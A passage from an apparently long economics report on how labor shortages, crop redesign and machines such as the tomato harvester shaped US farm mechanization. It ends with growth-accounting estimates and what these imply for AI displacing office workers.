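Wages for a particular crop could still rise sharply. Working Immigrants' *Melons, pickles and post-Bracero employer response* (2017) summarizes an estimate that wages for winter melons rose by 67 percent and farmers employed far more Americans, but acreage fell by 26 percent and total employment by 22 percent. The price of melons rose by only 6 percent. Some of the wage increase may have had other causes, because farm pay was rising nationwide at the time.

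Michigan's pickle growers fell somewhere in between. They planted fewer cucumbers in 1965 and 1966, then expanded again in 1967 as more of them used a mechanical harvester.

### Did scarcity produce new inventions?

The tomato harvester already existed in 1964, so its rapid spread shows only that a shortage of workers can speed up a machine's adoption. In theory, a shortage could either encourage or discourage invention, because it makes machines that replace workers, such as harvesters, more valuable but leaves fewer potential users for tools that make each worker more productive.

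San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, tested this with patents. He searched the text of American patents for harvesting and mowing machines from 1948 to 1985 and matched 2,563 of them to 16 crops. Foreign workers had supplied from 2 percent of seasonal labor in tobacco to 55 percent in lettuce. San then compared how patenting changed across these crops after the program ended.

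Each additional percentage point of foreign workers in a crop's labor force before 1965 led to 3.3 percent more patents a year afterward. A crop whose foreign share was 10 points higher thus gained about 39 percent more patents. The effect falls to 2.3 percent per point when San gives more weight to frequently cited patents. It is stronger for the tasks that took the most labor, as we would expect if inventors were trying to replace workers.

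Patenting rose almost immediately and peaked three or four years after the program ended. San thinks some of the inventions must have been nearly ready, and the shortage gave their inventors a reason to finish them. But patenting in the affected crops stayed high for at least 15 years, so the shortage probably also led to new ideas.

The sample of 16 crops is small, but the result holds when San adds more crops or counts the patents differently. The effect is somewhat larger when he predicts each crop's use of foreign workers from how close to Mexico farmers grew it.

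A patent is still far from a machine that farmers want, as the century of failed cotton pickers shows. Lettuce lost a larger share of its workers than any other crop in San's data, yet people still cut most head lettuce by hand. A shortage of workers can encourage more attempts to build a machine, but it doesn't make the machine easier to design. San also finds that farmland lost value in the affected counties of states that had used braceros. New machines did not make up for the lost workers there, just as they had not for the Mississippi planters.

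Wages and labor supply helped decide when farms mechanized, but mostly once a good machine existed. A loss of workers sped up the mechanization of the tomato harvest by years. In mining and lettuce, it mainly reduced output or increased effort because no good machine was available.

### Farm labor policy since 2025

In 2025 the US government pushed farm labor costs in two directions. Stricter immigration enforcement threatened the supply of undocumented workers, who do much of the hand labor on American farms. Then, in October, the Department of Labor lowered the minimum pay for foreign workers on H-2A visas, the main guest-worker program for farms today, and let employers deduct an amount for the housing they have to provide. The department estimated that farmers would pay these workers about $2.5 billion less a year. It justified the change partly by warning that enforcement was making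 farm labor scarce enough to threaten food production.

This is nearly the reverse of the 1960s, when the government first made guest workers more expensive and then excluded them. The break-even rule implies that the new policy gives growers who can get enough visas less reason to buy a machine, but gives those who relied on undocumented workers and can't use the visa program more reason to buy one, if a suitable machine exists.

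The combined effect on machine purchases is unclear. Crop prices and interest rates also affect what farmers buy. The Department of Agriculture ended its main survey of farm wages in 2025, which makes changes in pay harder to track. New inventions would take longer to appear. If inventors respond as quickly as they did after 1964, patents would peak around 2028 or 2029.

### Would displaced office workers delay robots?

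AI could change the supply of physical labor far more than any of these events did. If it takes over most cognitive tasks, some of the people who lose their jobs will look for physical work. That could lower wages for physical work and make robots less attractive. San makes a similar argument about AI in general, that automation frees workers, which makes labor cheaper and weakens the reason to automate further.

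But by making cognitive work cheap, AI could also make physical work more valuable. If a builder can get designs, permits and schedules almost for free, more projects become worth building, and each one still needs electricians. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, pay outside cognitive occupations rises by a third for this reason.

The weak-link production function of Jones and Tonetti gives a condition for each outcome. In a competitive market, pay for physical work changes as follows, where σ is again the elasticity of substitution between tasks:

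new wage ÷ old wage = (growth factor of output ÷ growth factor of physical labor)^(1/σ)

Physical wages therefore rise if output grows by a larger factor than the amount of physical labor, and fall if output grows by a smaller factor.

The table covers the limiting case in which AI supplies unlimited cognitive work. It assumes that cognitive workers, physical workers and the owners of capital each receive a third of income at the start, and that the amount of capital stays the same. It shows the new physical wage as a multiple of the old one, depending on how many displaced cognitive workers switch to physical work.

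| Elasticity σ | Nobody switches | Half switch | Everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, wages for physical work fall once more than about 35 percent of the displaced workers switch to it. At 0.5 or above, wages don't fall even if all of them switch. So the less useful someone expects thinking to be without more physical work, the more they should worry about displaced workers crowding into physical jobs. The table probably overstates the crowding, because a former accountant won't immediately be as useful on a building site as an experienced worker. Additional investment would also raise wages.

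While AI is only slightly cheaper than an office worker, replacing the worker barely raises output, but the worker still loses a job. Displaced office workers could therefore crowd into physical jobs at first, with wages for those jobs rising only later, as AI improves and output grows.

Displaced workers would also crowd into some jobs more than others. People can learn delivery work in days, while becoming an electrician takes years. They might therefore hold down pay in warehouses and delivery while electricians remained scarce. The immigration quotas were similarly uneven in their effects, since cities replaced their lost workers within the decade and farms did not.

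Wages may be a poor guide to whether labor supply is affecting mechanization. In the tomato example, adding workers has the opposite effect of removing them. If 5,000 more hours of labor become available, farmers use fewer machines, but the wage stays at $1.50. Where robots and people already do the same job, extra workers could likewise slow the spread of robots without any visible fall in pay, so robot sales would be a better indicator than wages.

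Even a large fall in wages might not delay robots for long if they were getting cheaper quickly. In the worst case in the table, wages for physical work fall by 63 percent. The cost of an hour of robot work would fall by the same percentage in about four and a half years if it dropped 20 percent a year, or in about 19 years if it dropped only 5 percent a year.

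## How were crops and farm work redesigned so that machines could do them?

California's tomato growers switched to machines within about three years of losing their guest workers. Lettuce growers lost workers at the same time but had no good machine to switch to. Much of the difference came from the plants. Scientists had spent more than a decade breeding a tomato that a fairly crude machine could harvest in one pass. Lettuce workers still had to return to a field several times to choose the heads that were ready.

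Task redesign means changing the crop, the field, the workplace or the product so that a machine can do the work. To mechanize farm work, engineers and plant breeders usually made such changes until a simple machine was good enough. Engineers rarely built machines that copied the human hand. In UC ANR's *What it Takes to Successfully Introduce Mechanization of Harvest*, a University of California farm adviser tells berry growers that there is apparently no precedent for a machine that "picks fruit like a person" in the fields they have now.

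Philip Martin, an agricultural economist, gives two rules in a 2024 report for the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favors less immigration. It is easier to mechanize harvesting a whole field in one pass than picking only what is ripe, because machines lack people's ability to recognize ripe fruit. It is also easier to mechanize crops for canning, freezing or crushing than crops sold fresh, because fresh crops have to be handled gently, which people can do and machines can't.

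Jones and Tonetti's growth model has a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out most of this redesign. If redesign is common, a task that no robot can do may be less of a bottleneck than it is in the model. How much less depends on how long the redesign takes.

### The tomato and its harvester

Jack Hanna, a plant breeder at the University of California, Davis, saw as early as 1942 that mechanical harvesting would need a different kind of tomato, according to American Heritage's *UC-Blackwelder Tomato Harvester*. The fruit on an ordinary plant ripened at different times, so pickers went through each field three to six times, but a machine that cut down the whole plant could harvest it only once.

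In 1949 Hanna took his early results to the university's engineers and began working with one of them, Coby Lorenzen. According to Runsten and LeVeen's *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture* (1981), the engineers drew up a design for a harvester and concluded that Hanna would have to change the plant much more drastically. So most of the work over the next ten years was plant breeding.

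The tomato harvester's blade cuts the plant just below the soil. The machine then lifts the plant into a shaker, which separates the fruit from the vine, and belts carry the fruit past a sorting crew and into bins. According to de la Peña (2013), each step ruined some kind of tomato. Soft ones burst at the blade, firmly attached ones turned to pulp in the shaker, and others were crushed in the bin by the weight of the fruit above them.

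Hanna and Lorenzen tested new tomato plants and new harvesting machines together, usually on an annual trip to El Centro, and worked out what to change in each on the drive home. Hanna had to learn to "look at a plant mechanically", which meant putting flavor, juiciness and appearance second. Colleagues ridiculed them for most of a decade. In 1959 they had a thick-skinned, oval tomato, the VF-145, and a machine that could pick it.

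They had little money for most of that time. The state's tomato growers' association gave Hanna $1,000 in 1956, when guest workers were plentiful and the machine seemed irrelevant to most growers. The association paid for a "crash program" only after Congress began debating the end of the guest-worker program in 1959. After 12 years of joint work, a commercial harvester was available by 1961 from Blackwelder, a local manufacturer. That year, 25 machines picked about half a percent of the crop, according to The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* (2021).

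Growers then adopted the system quickly, although it was still unfinished. The table uses Runsten and LeVeen's figures for California's processing tomatoes. Their machine shares differ by a few percentage points from those of Clemens and colleagues.

| Year | Share of crop picked by machine | Tons per acre | Weeks of harvest work per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 3.5% | 21.0 | 126 |
| 1965 | 20% | 20.1 | 108 |
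| 1966 | 70% | 19.3 | 92 |
| 1967 | 80% | 17.1 | 78 |
| 1968 | 92% | 21.2 | 60 |
| 1970 | 100% | 23.8 | 46 |
| 1975 | 100% | 24.3 | 35 |

Between 1964 and 1967, the yield per acre fell by 19 percent. Weather and new land may explain part of this, but Runsten and LeVeen say that losses were large because the new tomatoes were still too fragile and ripened too unevenly. Breeders solved these problems only after 1970. Growers accepted the losses partly because the machine reduced costs by $5.41 to $7.47 a ton, on a crop that sold for $25 to $39 a ton in those years.

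Growers also had to change their fields to suit the machine. Vegetable Growers News' *Decades of development lead to mechanization of agriculture* (2016) explains that the harvester needed flat land and rows at least 600 feet long, because turning wasted time. Growers had to control weeds better and time their planting and watering so that a whole field ripened together. De la Peña quotes a farm adviser who said, "we are all going to have to re-learn how to grow tomatoes". Much of the industry moved south to the flat, irrigated land around Fresno. The machines broke down constantly, and nearly all of those from the first year of mass production had to go back to the machinist.

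Tomato growers could not switch to machine picking alone, because their contracts with canners specified which seed to plant and what quality to deliver. The canners had to rebuild their receiving areas, wash and sort more fruit, and work different hours. They now received tomatoes in 12.5-ton truckloads instead of 50-pound boxes, which made quality disputes more serious. At the prices Martin uses, a rejected box would cost the grower $2 and a rejected truckload $1,000. Government-run stations settled the problem by testing random samples from each load. At first, some canners paid extra for machine-picked tomatoes, while others tried to pay less.

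Early tomato harvesters picked the fruit, but people still had to sort it. Each machine carried about 12 workers, who stood beside the belts and removed green tomatoes, damaged ones and clods of dirt. Huffman (2012), in *The Status of Labor-saving Mechanization in U.S. Fruit and Vegetable Harvesting*, reports that these machines cut harvest labor from 5.3 hours per ton to 2.9, which was still more than half of what harvesting by hand had required.

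In the mid-1970s, manufacturers added electronic sorters that detected each tomato's color and separated the ripe fruit with blasts of air. The crew fell to between two and four workers. With better shakers, plants and fields, labor fell to 0.4 hours per ton, 92 percent less than picking by hand required. The California Department of Food and Agriculture dates that figure to 1990, about four decades after Hanna and Lorenzen started.

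The redesign made identifying ripe tomatoes simple enough for 1970s electronics. The harvester moved the tomatoes onto a belt, which carried them one after another past the electronic sorter's fixed sensor. The sorter could not have found a ripe tomato on the plant, where leaves and other fruit hide it.

### Cotton, sugar beets, vineyards and orchards

Texas cotton farmers discovered by accident how much mechanical harvesting depends on the plant. In 1926, those in the Panhandle had too few pickers and faced losing 500,000 bales. They built thousands of sleds, mostly wagon beds with a row of long teeth across the front, and had horses or mules pull them along the rows to strip off the cotton. In a 1928 account reproduced in PRINT's *Lessons From Cotton's Slow-Motion Robot Takeover*, the cotton broker Frank Inman put the cost of this method at about $2 a bale, compared with $17 for the cheapest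 hand-harvested cotton.

The sleds worked because the plants there were small and their bolls opened at about the same time, so one pass was enough. Cotton gins had also installed machinery to remove the dirt, leaves and hulls. The same sleds would have been useless on Georgia's larger plants.

To use machines elsewhere, growers needed different cotton plants and different gins. Breeders developed shorter plants whose bolls opened at the same time. Farmers sprayed chemicals that made the leaves drop before harvest, so fewer leaves ended up in the bales. Gins added dryers because machine-picked cotton held more moisture. Weedkillers were just as important, because as long as a farmer still needed people to hoe the field in early summer, replacing them at harvest saved little.

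The researchers behind these changes to cotton worked almost independently of one another, whereas the tomato researchers planned theirs as a team. The magazine Science for the People considered this a major reason why tomatoes were mechanized faster. Cotton took about 40 years from the Texas sleds to the year when machines picked 90 percent of the American crop, while tomatoes took 21 years from the start of joint work to complete adoption. The comparison is rough, because the Depression and the war delayed the mechanization of cotton and the loss of guest workers sped up that of tomatoes.

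One drawback of the redesign is that weather damages the early cotton while farmers wait to harvest the whole crop at once. According to *Autonomous Navigation of a Center-Articulated and Hydrostatic Transmission Rover*, they wait about 50 days after the first bolls open before they strip the leaves and harvest.

Sugar beets were hard to mechanize because a natural beet seed is a cluster that sends up several seedlings, which workers had to thin with hoes in every row each spring. The fall harvest was also among the hardest jobs in farming. California's agricultural research station and the US Department of Agriculture began studying both problems in 1931, and a workable harvester existed by 1940. World War II then drew workers away, and California's beet plantings fell from 170,000 to 70,000 acres in 1942.

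The next year, growers settled for the crude harvester and a processed seed that produced close to one seedling per seed, and the sugar factories accepted beets with badly trimmed tops. Runsten and LeVeen report that California had fully mechanized its beet harvest by the end of the war. The rest of the country took until 1958.

In 1956, breeders perfected a seed that naturally produces one seedling. With precise planting, it could have eliminated thinning, but in 1976 people still did 40 percent of the thinning by hand. Farmers kept paying for hand thinning because it cost them so little. The work came in spring, when farms needed few other workers, and immigration kept labor cheap.

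Vineyards and orchards take longer to redesign because the plants live for decades. Nuts were the easiest crop to mechanize because a machine can grip an almond tree and shake it, and the shells protect the nuts when they fall. According to *Balancing the Scales*, mechanical harvesting emerged in the 1970s for almonds, pistachios, juice grapes and some wine grapes. A wine-grape harvester straddles a row of vines and knocks the fruit loose with rotating arms, so it needs vines trellised in straight rows. Machines now harvest about 90 percent of California's wine grapes.

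Raisin growers have been able to make a similar change since the 1960s, but most have not. Traditionally, workers cut the bunches and lay them on trays on the ground to dry, which takes 19.2 hours of labor per ton of raisins. Growers can instead let the grapes dry on the vine and harvest them by machine. Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, find that this takes about 4.5 hours per ton and produces four tons per acre instead of two. It also requires new vines, a new trellis and new equipment, which cost $13,994 an acre. The investment pays for itself at 2016 wages, but growers had made it on only about 9 percent of the acreage by 2017.

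A less ambitious system does almost as well, at 4.4 hours per ton. Growers keep a conventional vineyard but cut the canes so that the grapes dry enough for a machine to remove them and lay them on a continuous paper tray. The system spread quickly after 2002, when raisin prices had fallen by 56 percent and workers were getting scarcer, and reached about 20 percent of the acreage by 2017. Growers evidently preferred the redesign that let them keep their vines. Martin adds that many raisin growers are over 60 and have small vineyards, which gives them little reason to replant.

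Apple growers are partway through a similar change. They are planting new varieties on trellises, so that the branches form narrow walls of fruit that workers or machines can reach easily. Many of these growers want their pickers to work faster now, and the walls would also suit robots later. But replacing older orchards takes time. Moving platforms that pickers can use instead of ladders have been on sale since the 1990s. In a 2015 survey that *Balancing the Scales* cites, only 11 percent of Washington State's apple operations used them, mainly because they did not fit the existing orchards. Some growers with suitable trees also chose not to use them, because everyone on a platform has to work at the pace of the slowest picker.

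### Where redesign failed

Fresh fruit and vegetables have resisted machines because buyers reject damaged produce. Blueberries show how much this matters. Martin reports that growers receive about $2 a pound for fresh berries but less than $1 for berries that go into freezers or other foods. Picking costs about 50 cents a pound by hand and 20 cents or less by machine. The machine therefore saves about 30 cents on every pound, but loses the grower more than a dollar on each pound that is no longer good enough to sell fresh. It pays only if it downgrades less than about 30 percent of the berries:

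30 cents saved per pound ÷ 100 cents lost per downgraded pound = 30%

Growers of tomatoes for ketchup have no such price to lose. Growers still rely mostly on hand picking for tomatoes sold fresh. Huffman puts the cost of harvesting at about $615 a ton for fresh strawberries picked by hand and $28 a ton for California's processing tomatoes.

Strawberries bruise easily too, and they grow in clusters of ripe and unripe fruit that keep ripening for months. Engineers are working on harvesters, but to use them growers would have to train the plants to hang over the edges of hardened rows. In early 2024 Martin expected people to keep picking most strawberries by hand for another decade.

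Iceberg lettuce also matures unevenly. Growers have mostly made the hand work faster, for example by having cutters lay the heads on a moving table that carries them to the people who wrap and box them. The exception is baby leaf lettuce, where the industry changed the product to one that a machine can mow like grass.

Some attempts to mechanize harvesting failed even for crops grown for processing. Florida grows most of its oranges for juice, so bruises hardly matter, and engineers built machines that shake the fruit from the tree. But ripe oranges stay firmly attached, so the shaking damaged the trees. Some late varieties also carry next year's crop while this year's is ripe. Researchers worked on a spray that would loosen only the ripe fruit, but regulators had not approved it by 2012. Then a disease began to kill the trees, and growers did not want to stress them further. Huffman reports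 that machine harvesting peaked at about 7 percent of the acreage in the 2008–09 season.

The failure to mechanize the white asparagus harvest is perhaps the most instructive, because the machine was about as good as the early tomato harvester. Workers had to cut each spear 8 to 10 inches below the surface and go through the field every day. A San Jose firm built a harvester in 1951, but guest workers were cheaper. The university took it up again in 1964 and tested it for two years.

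By then the growers had lost their guest workers and Taiwan had started canning white asparagus for export. The United States supplied 76 percent of West Germany's canned asparagus imports in 1964 and less than 1 percent in 1971, while Taiwan's share rose from 1 percent to 95 percent. Runsten and LeVeen think California might have mechanized the crop within a few years if Taiwan had not entered the market. Hanna had been breeding tomatoes for machines for at least 15 years when the shortage came, but breeding for a more uniform asparagus plant began only later.

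Growers can also switch from a crop that machines can't pick to one that they can. Between 2010 and 2020, California's plum harvest fell by 73 percent and its apricot harvest by 80 percent, while its almond harvest rose by 83 percent, according to Growing Produce's *California Specialty Crop Sizes Reveal Farmworker Woes*. Demand for nuts in Asia explains part of this change. Still, switching crops can raise the share of farm work that machines do without anyone inventing a machine, although people who want plums then have to get them from elsewhere.

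Experts underestimated how many projects would fail. Around 1970, a three-volume study for the US Department of Labor concluded that most efforts then under way to mechanize fruit and vegetables would succeed, and that farms would need no seasonal workers within a decade. The researchers, who had just watched tomato growers switch almost entirely to machines, were too optimistic, whereas forecasters in the 1940s had been too cautious about the cotton picker.

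### Who gained from the tomato harvester and who paid?

The public paid for much of the research through the University of California. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated that the gross return to society on all public and private research spending was around 1,000 percent. They found that the net return would still have been highly favorable if the displaced workers had received compensation for their lost wages. The pickers received none and had no organization to demand it.

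The savings per ton make a high return plausible. On the 1970 crop of 3.4 million tons, a saving of $5.41 to $7.47 a ton comes to between $18 million and $25 million a year. It is less clear who received these savings. The inflation-adjusted price paid to growers fell by a fifth between 1964 and 1970, which would have helped canners and consumers. By 1976 the price was back at its 1964 level, though it might have been higher without the machine. These figures also leave out the loss to people who liked the taste of the old tomatoes.

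The harvest employed about 50,000 people in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972. *From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) gives the loss as 32,000 jobs. But 80 to 90 percent of the workers in the last years of hand picking were Mexican guest workers, whom the government would have excluded anyway. So the machine mainly eliminated jobs that American residents or later immigrants might have taken at higher pay.

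The new jobs went to different people. About 80 percent of the sorters were women, and growers paid them 15 to 25 cents an hour less than pickers. Cheaper harvesting also helped the industry grow, which created work in canneries, trucking and manufacturing. Runsten and LeVeen cite a study that found these jobs roughly equaled the number lost, but they doubt that many former pickers got them. Total harvest work in the fields fell by 59 percent between 1964 and 1970, then recovered to two thirds of its 1964 level by 1975 because the crop had more than doubled.

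Accounts differ widely on how far the number of tomato growers fell. Carlisle-Cummins writes that 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business within five years, and The Henry Ford reports that the number of growers fell 82 percent by 1971. These figures do not fit the California records. A survey that Runsten and LeVeen reproduce found only 1,072 growers of canning tomatoes in the state in 1964, so the figure of 5,000 may include growers in other states or growers of other kinds of tomato.

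Dividing the state's total acreage by the average acreage per farm, which Vegetable Growers News puts at 91 in 1956 and 362 in 1976, gives roughly 1,700 growers in 1956 and 650 in 1976. The number fell by more than a third between 1956 and 1964, when people still picked nearly all of the crop, and then by about 40 percent between 1964 and 1976. The machine clearly favored large farms, since an early harvester needed about 100 acres and two thirds of the growers had less, but it was not the only reason that small growers left.

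Farm workers and small farmers who lost out eventually fought back. When electronic sorters began to replace the sorting crews, a spokesperson for the United Farm Workers union asked California's legislature to halt research that eliminated jobs until someone had studied its effects and the state had arranged compensation. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* reports that a university vice-president admitted that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was analyzing those effects. In 1979 a group of small farmers and farm workers sued the university for spending public money on research that mainly helped large growers. They won at first but lost on appeal ten years later. Around the time they sued, the US secretary of agriculture cut off federal money for labor-saving farm research in California.

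An earlier paper for the Center for Immigration Studies argues that these policies, together with a large supply of farm workers, stalled harvest mechanization after 1980. The two causes are hard to separate, because growers with plenty of cheap labor had little reason to pay for the research themselves. It is plausible that failing to compensate the tomato workers made later machines harder to develop. Governments that want AI and robots to spread quickly might therefore have a practical as well as a moral reason to compensate the workers these technologies displace.

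### Which of these steps could AI shorten?

Robots do not need to match human hands and eyes if people can rearrange the work around a simpler machine. Tests of how well robots do today's tasks in today's surroundings will therefore understate what they can take over, especially where redesign is cheap. But redesign and adoption take time. Developing a workable tomato plant and harvester took about ten years. The harvester went on sale two years later, workers became scarce four years after that, and growers took another five years to finish switching.

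AI could probably help most with the ten years of searching. Hanna and Lorenzen learned slowly because they needed a field of ripe experimental tomatoes for every test. AI might predict which plants to cross and reject bad machine designs before anyone built them, although simulations still handle friction and contact poorly. Breeders would still have to wait for the plants to fruit, which takes months for a new tomato and years for a new apple tree. A faster search also might not have led tomato growers to switch to machine harvesting much sooner. If AI had cut the ten years to two, the machine would have been ready in the early 1950s, when guest workers were plentiful and few growers wanted it. A faster search matters more when it starts after workers have become scarce.

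AI can also reduce how much growers have to change the plant. *A review of visual perception technology for intelligent fruit harvesting robots* describes machines that use cameras and depth sensors to find each fruit and judge its condition, so the whole crop no longer has to ripen on the same day. Even so, the developers of one apple-picking robot tested it on trees that growers had trained into a V shape, pruned to about 25 centimeters wide and thinned until each apple hung alone. Robots seem to work best when both their vision and the orchard are improved, and improving the orchard takes longer.

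Replanting and rebuilding take physical work, and the owner also has to give up something that still produces income. A grower who pulls out a healthy ten-year-old orchard loses several harvests, however good the new design is. Robots could make the construction cheaper, but only once they can already do a good deal of physical work.

Getting buyers to accept a redesigned crop is partly a problem of information. The sampling stations made truckloads of tomatoes acceptable by giving growers and canners a test that both trusted, and AI could make such tests cheaper and faster. But AI can't make people want the new product. Researchers have developed a cherry harvester that could cut harvest labor by 80 to 90 percent, but it picks the cherries without their stems, and shoppers would have to get used to buying them that way. A company that owns its warehouse and controls what happens there needs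 far fewer people to agree to a redesign.

How much time AI saves will therefore depend on which step is delaying the mechanization of a particular job. A better machine a few years earlier might have kept the white asparagus industry in California. Faster invention would have made little difference for raisins, because growers have been able to dry the grapes on the vine and harvest them by machine since the 1960s.

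## What did mechanized farming do for economic growth?

Mechanization helped make farming one of the fastest-improving industries in the United States, yet the country's overall growth stayed close to its usual rate. According to Jones and Tonetti, farm TFP, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, rose by 3.3 percent a year between 1950 and 2021, compared with 1.2 percent in private business as a whole. At those rates, over 71 years, productivity grows about tenfold in farming and a little more than doubles in private business.

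Jones and Tonetti measure an industry's output after subtracting what it buys from other industries, such as fertilizer and feed in the case of farming. Any saving is a larger percentage of this net output than of everything a farm sells, so productivity seems to grow faster. The tenfold figure therefore does not mean that the same resources now yield ten times as much food.

### How much of the gain came from machines?

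Jones and Tonetti split productivity growth into two parts:

TFP growth = growth from other sources + capital share × machines' lead

The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people improve at theirs. The other sources include people getting better at their work and anything else that raises output, presumably including better seeds and livestock. For farming the numbers are:

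3.3 = 1.5 + 0.57 × 3.2

The 1.5 is the most that other sources could have added, and the 3.2 is the smallest lead that fits the data. Both figures depend on how fast machines took over tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over about 2 percent of people's remaining farm tasks each year. At that rate, machines take over half of the remaining tasks in about 35 years, and by 2021 people were doing about a quarter of the tasks they had done in 1950.

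When machines take over a task, the remaining workers can concentrate on fewer tasks, which makes them look more productive even if they haven't improved at any of them. After an adjustment for labor's share of income, labor productivity on farms grew by 4.4 percent a year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, automation accounts for 2.9 percentage points of that growth (2.0 ÷ 0.7), which leaves 1.5 points that automation doesn't explain.

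Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950. Farmers could still have bought better tractors, but they could not have used machines for any task that people still did in 1950. As machines improved, the tasks they already did would have become cheap, and the rest would have made up most of the cost of farming. The capital share would have fallen to 13 percent or less by 2021, instead of the actual 66 percent. Farms would have lost at least 0.9 percentage points of TFP growth a year, or 28 percent of the total, and productivity would have risen about five and a half times at most.

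That is a much smaller loss than the 87 percent Jones and Tonetti calculate for private business. They attribute the difference to capital's share of farm income, which was so high that it had further to fall, and to the machines' lead, which was smaller in farming than in any other industry they studied. So even by this method, much of the progress on farms may have had little to do with machines replacing people.

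The results also depend on the inputs:

| Farming, 1950–2021 | Elasticity 0.1 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth from other sources, points a year (at most) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Machines' lead, points a year (at least) | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 (at least) | 22% | 28% | 39% | – |

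Jones and Tonetti leave the last cell blank, but their formulas imply a loss of only about 0.1 percentage points a year in that case, or 3 percent of farm productivity growth. Halving the automation rate therefore removes most of the evidence that automation drove farm productivity.

The rate comes from ChatGPT's task-by-task estimates. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, but decided that keeping their judgments consistent would take too much work. They instead asked ChatGPT to list 150 tasks for each industry that people could in principle do, and they weighted every task equally in the average. The printed instructions for the car industry refer to "the fraction of farms" that have automated each task, evidently a leftover from the farm version.

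An error of a factor of two would be easy to make. Suppose people did 55 percent of farm tasks in 1950. If machines took over 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year, people would have been doing 13 percent of all tasks in 2021. At 1 percent a year, they would have been doing 27 percent. It is hard to say which figure is closer without deciding what counts as a task and how much help from a machine makes it automated. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary. Repetition would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time, but farm records could. Researchers know, for example, what share of the cotton crop machines picked each year.

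### Why did national growth not rise to match?

The productivity figures are more reliable than the estimate of how much automation contributed to them. Even if that estimate is wrong, it is still worth asking why such fast progress on farms did so little for the national growth rate.

An industry's contribution to GDP growth depends on how fast it grows and how large it is. Farming was already a fairly small share of the economy in 1950, and its share kept shrinking as it improved. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2005), the agency that calculates US GDP, puts agriculture, forestry and fishing at 8.2 percent of GDP in 1947 and 1.7 percent in 1987. Over those forty years their output grew by 2.6 percent a year, while GDP grew by 3.6 percent. Their prices rose by 0.9 percent a year, while prices in general rose by 4.0 percent, so farm products became about 70 percent cheaper relative to everything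 else.

Low prices alone can't explain why farm output grew more slowly than the economy, because people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The other cause is that people spend only a little more on food as they get richer. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which finds that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of the historical shift between industries and relative prices for about a quarter.

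Farmers therefore used much of their higher productivity to farm with fewer workers, and produced only somewhat more food. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real farm output* series, farms' net output was only 3.5 percent higher in 1940 than in 1929, although tractors came to supply more than half of farm horsepower between those years. The Depression and drought also held output down.

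Between 1977 and 1987 farm output grew by 4.4 percent a year, while GDP grew by 3.1 percent. Farming's share of GDP still fell from 2.5 to 1.7 percent, because farm prices barely rose while other prices went up by more than 5 percent a year.

The table multiplies farm productivity growth of 3.3 percent by farming's share of GDP. The 1950 share is an estimate that assumes a steady rate of decline between the official figures for 1947 and 1957. The 2023 share, which covers farms only, comes from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*.

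| Year | Share of GDP | Points added to GDP growth | Farm productivity growth needed to add one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 8.2% | 0.27 | 12% |
| 1950 | about 6.6% | 0.22 | 15% |
| 1957 | 4.0% | 0.13 | 25% |
| 1987 | 1.7% | 0.06 | 59% |
| 2023 | 0.8% | 0.03 | 125% |

GAO's *U.S. Agriculture* (1995), a fact sheet from the audit office of the US Congress, gives similar shares for farms alone, 3.9 percent in 1960 and 1.4 percent in 1992. Some of the steep fall before 1957 probably came from food prices dropping from their level just after the war, rather than from machines.

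Added up year by year, these contributions raised GDP by only about 5 percent between 1950 and 2021, even though farm productivity rose tenfold. If farming had kept its 1950 share of the economy, the same progress would have added about 17 percent. Even if American farms could now produce the same food with no workers, land or machines, the saving would be only 0.8 percent of GDP.

The average American household still spends 12.9 percent of its budget on food, but most of that money pays for what happens after the crop leaves the farm. Agriculture, food and related industries together make up 5.5 percent of GDP, about seven times as much as farms alone. Much of the work in these other industries is physical, such as cooking, stocking shelves and driving trucks, so spending moved partly from one kind of physical work to another.

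### What did the workers who left farms add?

Multiplying growth by share leaves out the gain from workers moving to jobs where they produced more. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Persons engaged in production* counts 6.4 million people in agriculture, forestry and fishing in 1950, out of roughly 60 million workers nationwide. So about 11 percent of workers produced 6.6 percent of GDP, and the average farm worker produced about 59 percent as much, in dollars, as the average worker elsewhere.

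A worker who made up this whole difference by leaving the farm would have raised output by 43 percent of what the average American worker produced. By 2000 farming's share of workers had fallen to 1.9 percent, or almost 9 points lower. The gain from the move is therefore:

8.8% of workers × 0.43 = 3.8% of GDP

Over fifty years that is less than 0.1 points a year, but much of the movement out of farming came early. The number of people in farming fell by almost 1.6 million between 1950 and 1958, which by the same calculation added about 0.14 points a year. Together with the direct gain, farming added roughly 0.3 points a year to national growth in the 1950s, when GDP was growing by almost 4 percent a year.

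The gain was probably larger in the first half of the century, when farming's share of workers fell by about 27 percentage points. If the difference in output was the same then, the move added a little over 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

These are rough estimates, and probably too high. Farm workers had less schooling than other workers on average, and many who moved to cities took jobs that paid less than average. Some would also have left for better-paid jobs even without the tractor, so not all of the gain came from mechanization.

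AI might not bring a similar gain. Farm workers generally moved to industries where workers produced more, but office workers who lose their jobs to AI might have to take physical jobs that pay less than their old ones. These job changes could reduce growth, at least until pay for physical work rises. Any growth would then have to come from what AI produces and from new investment.

### Does spending always move away from what machines make?

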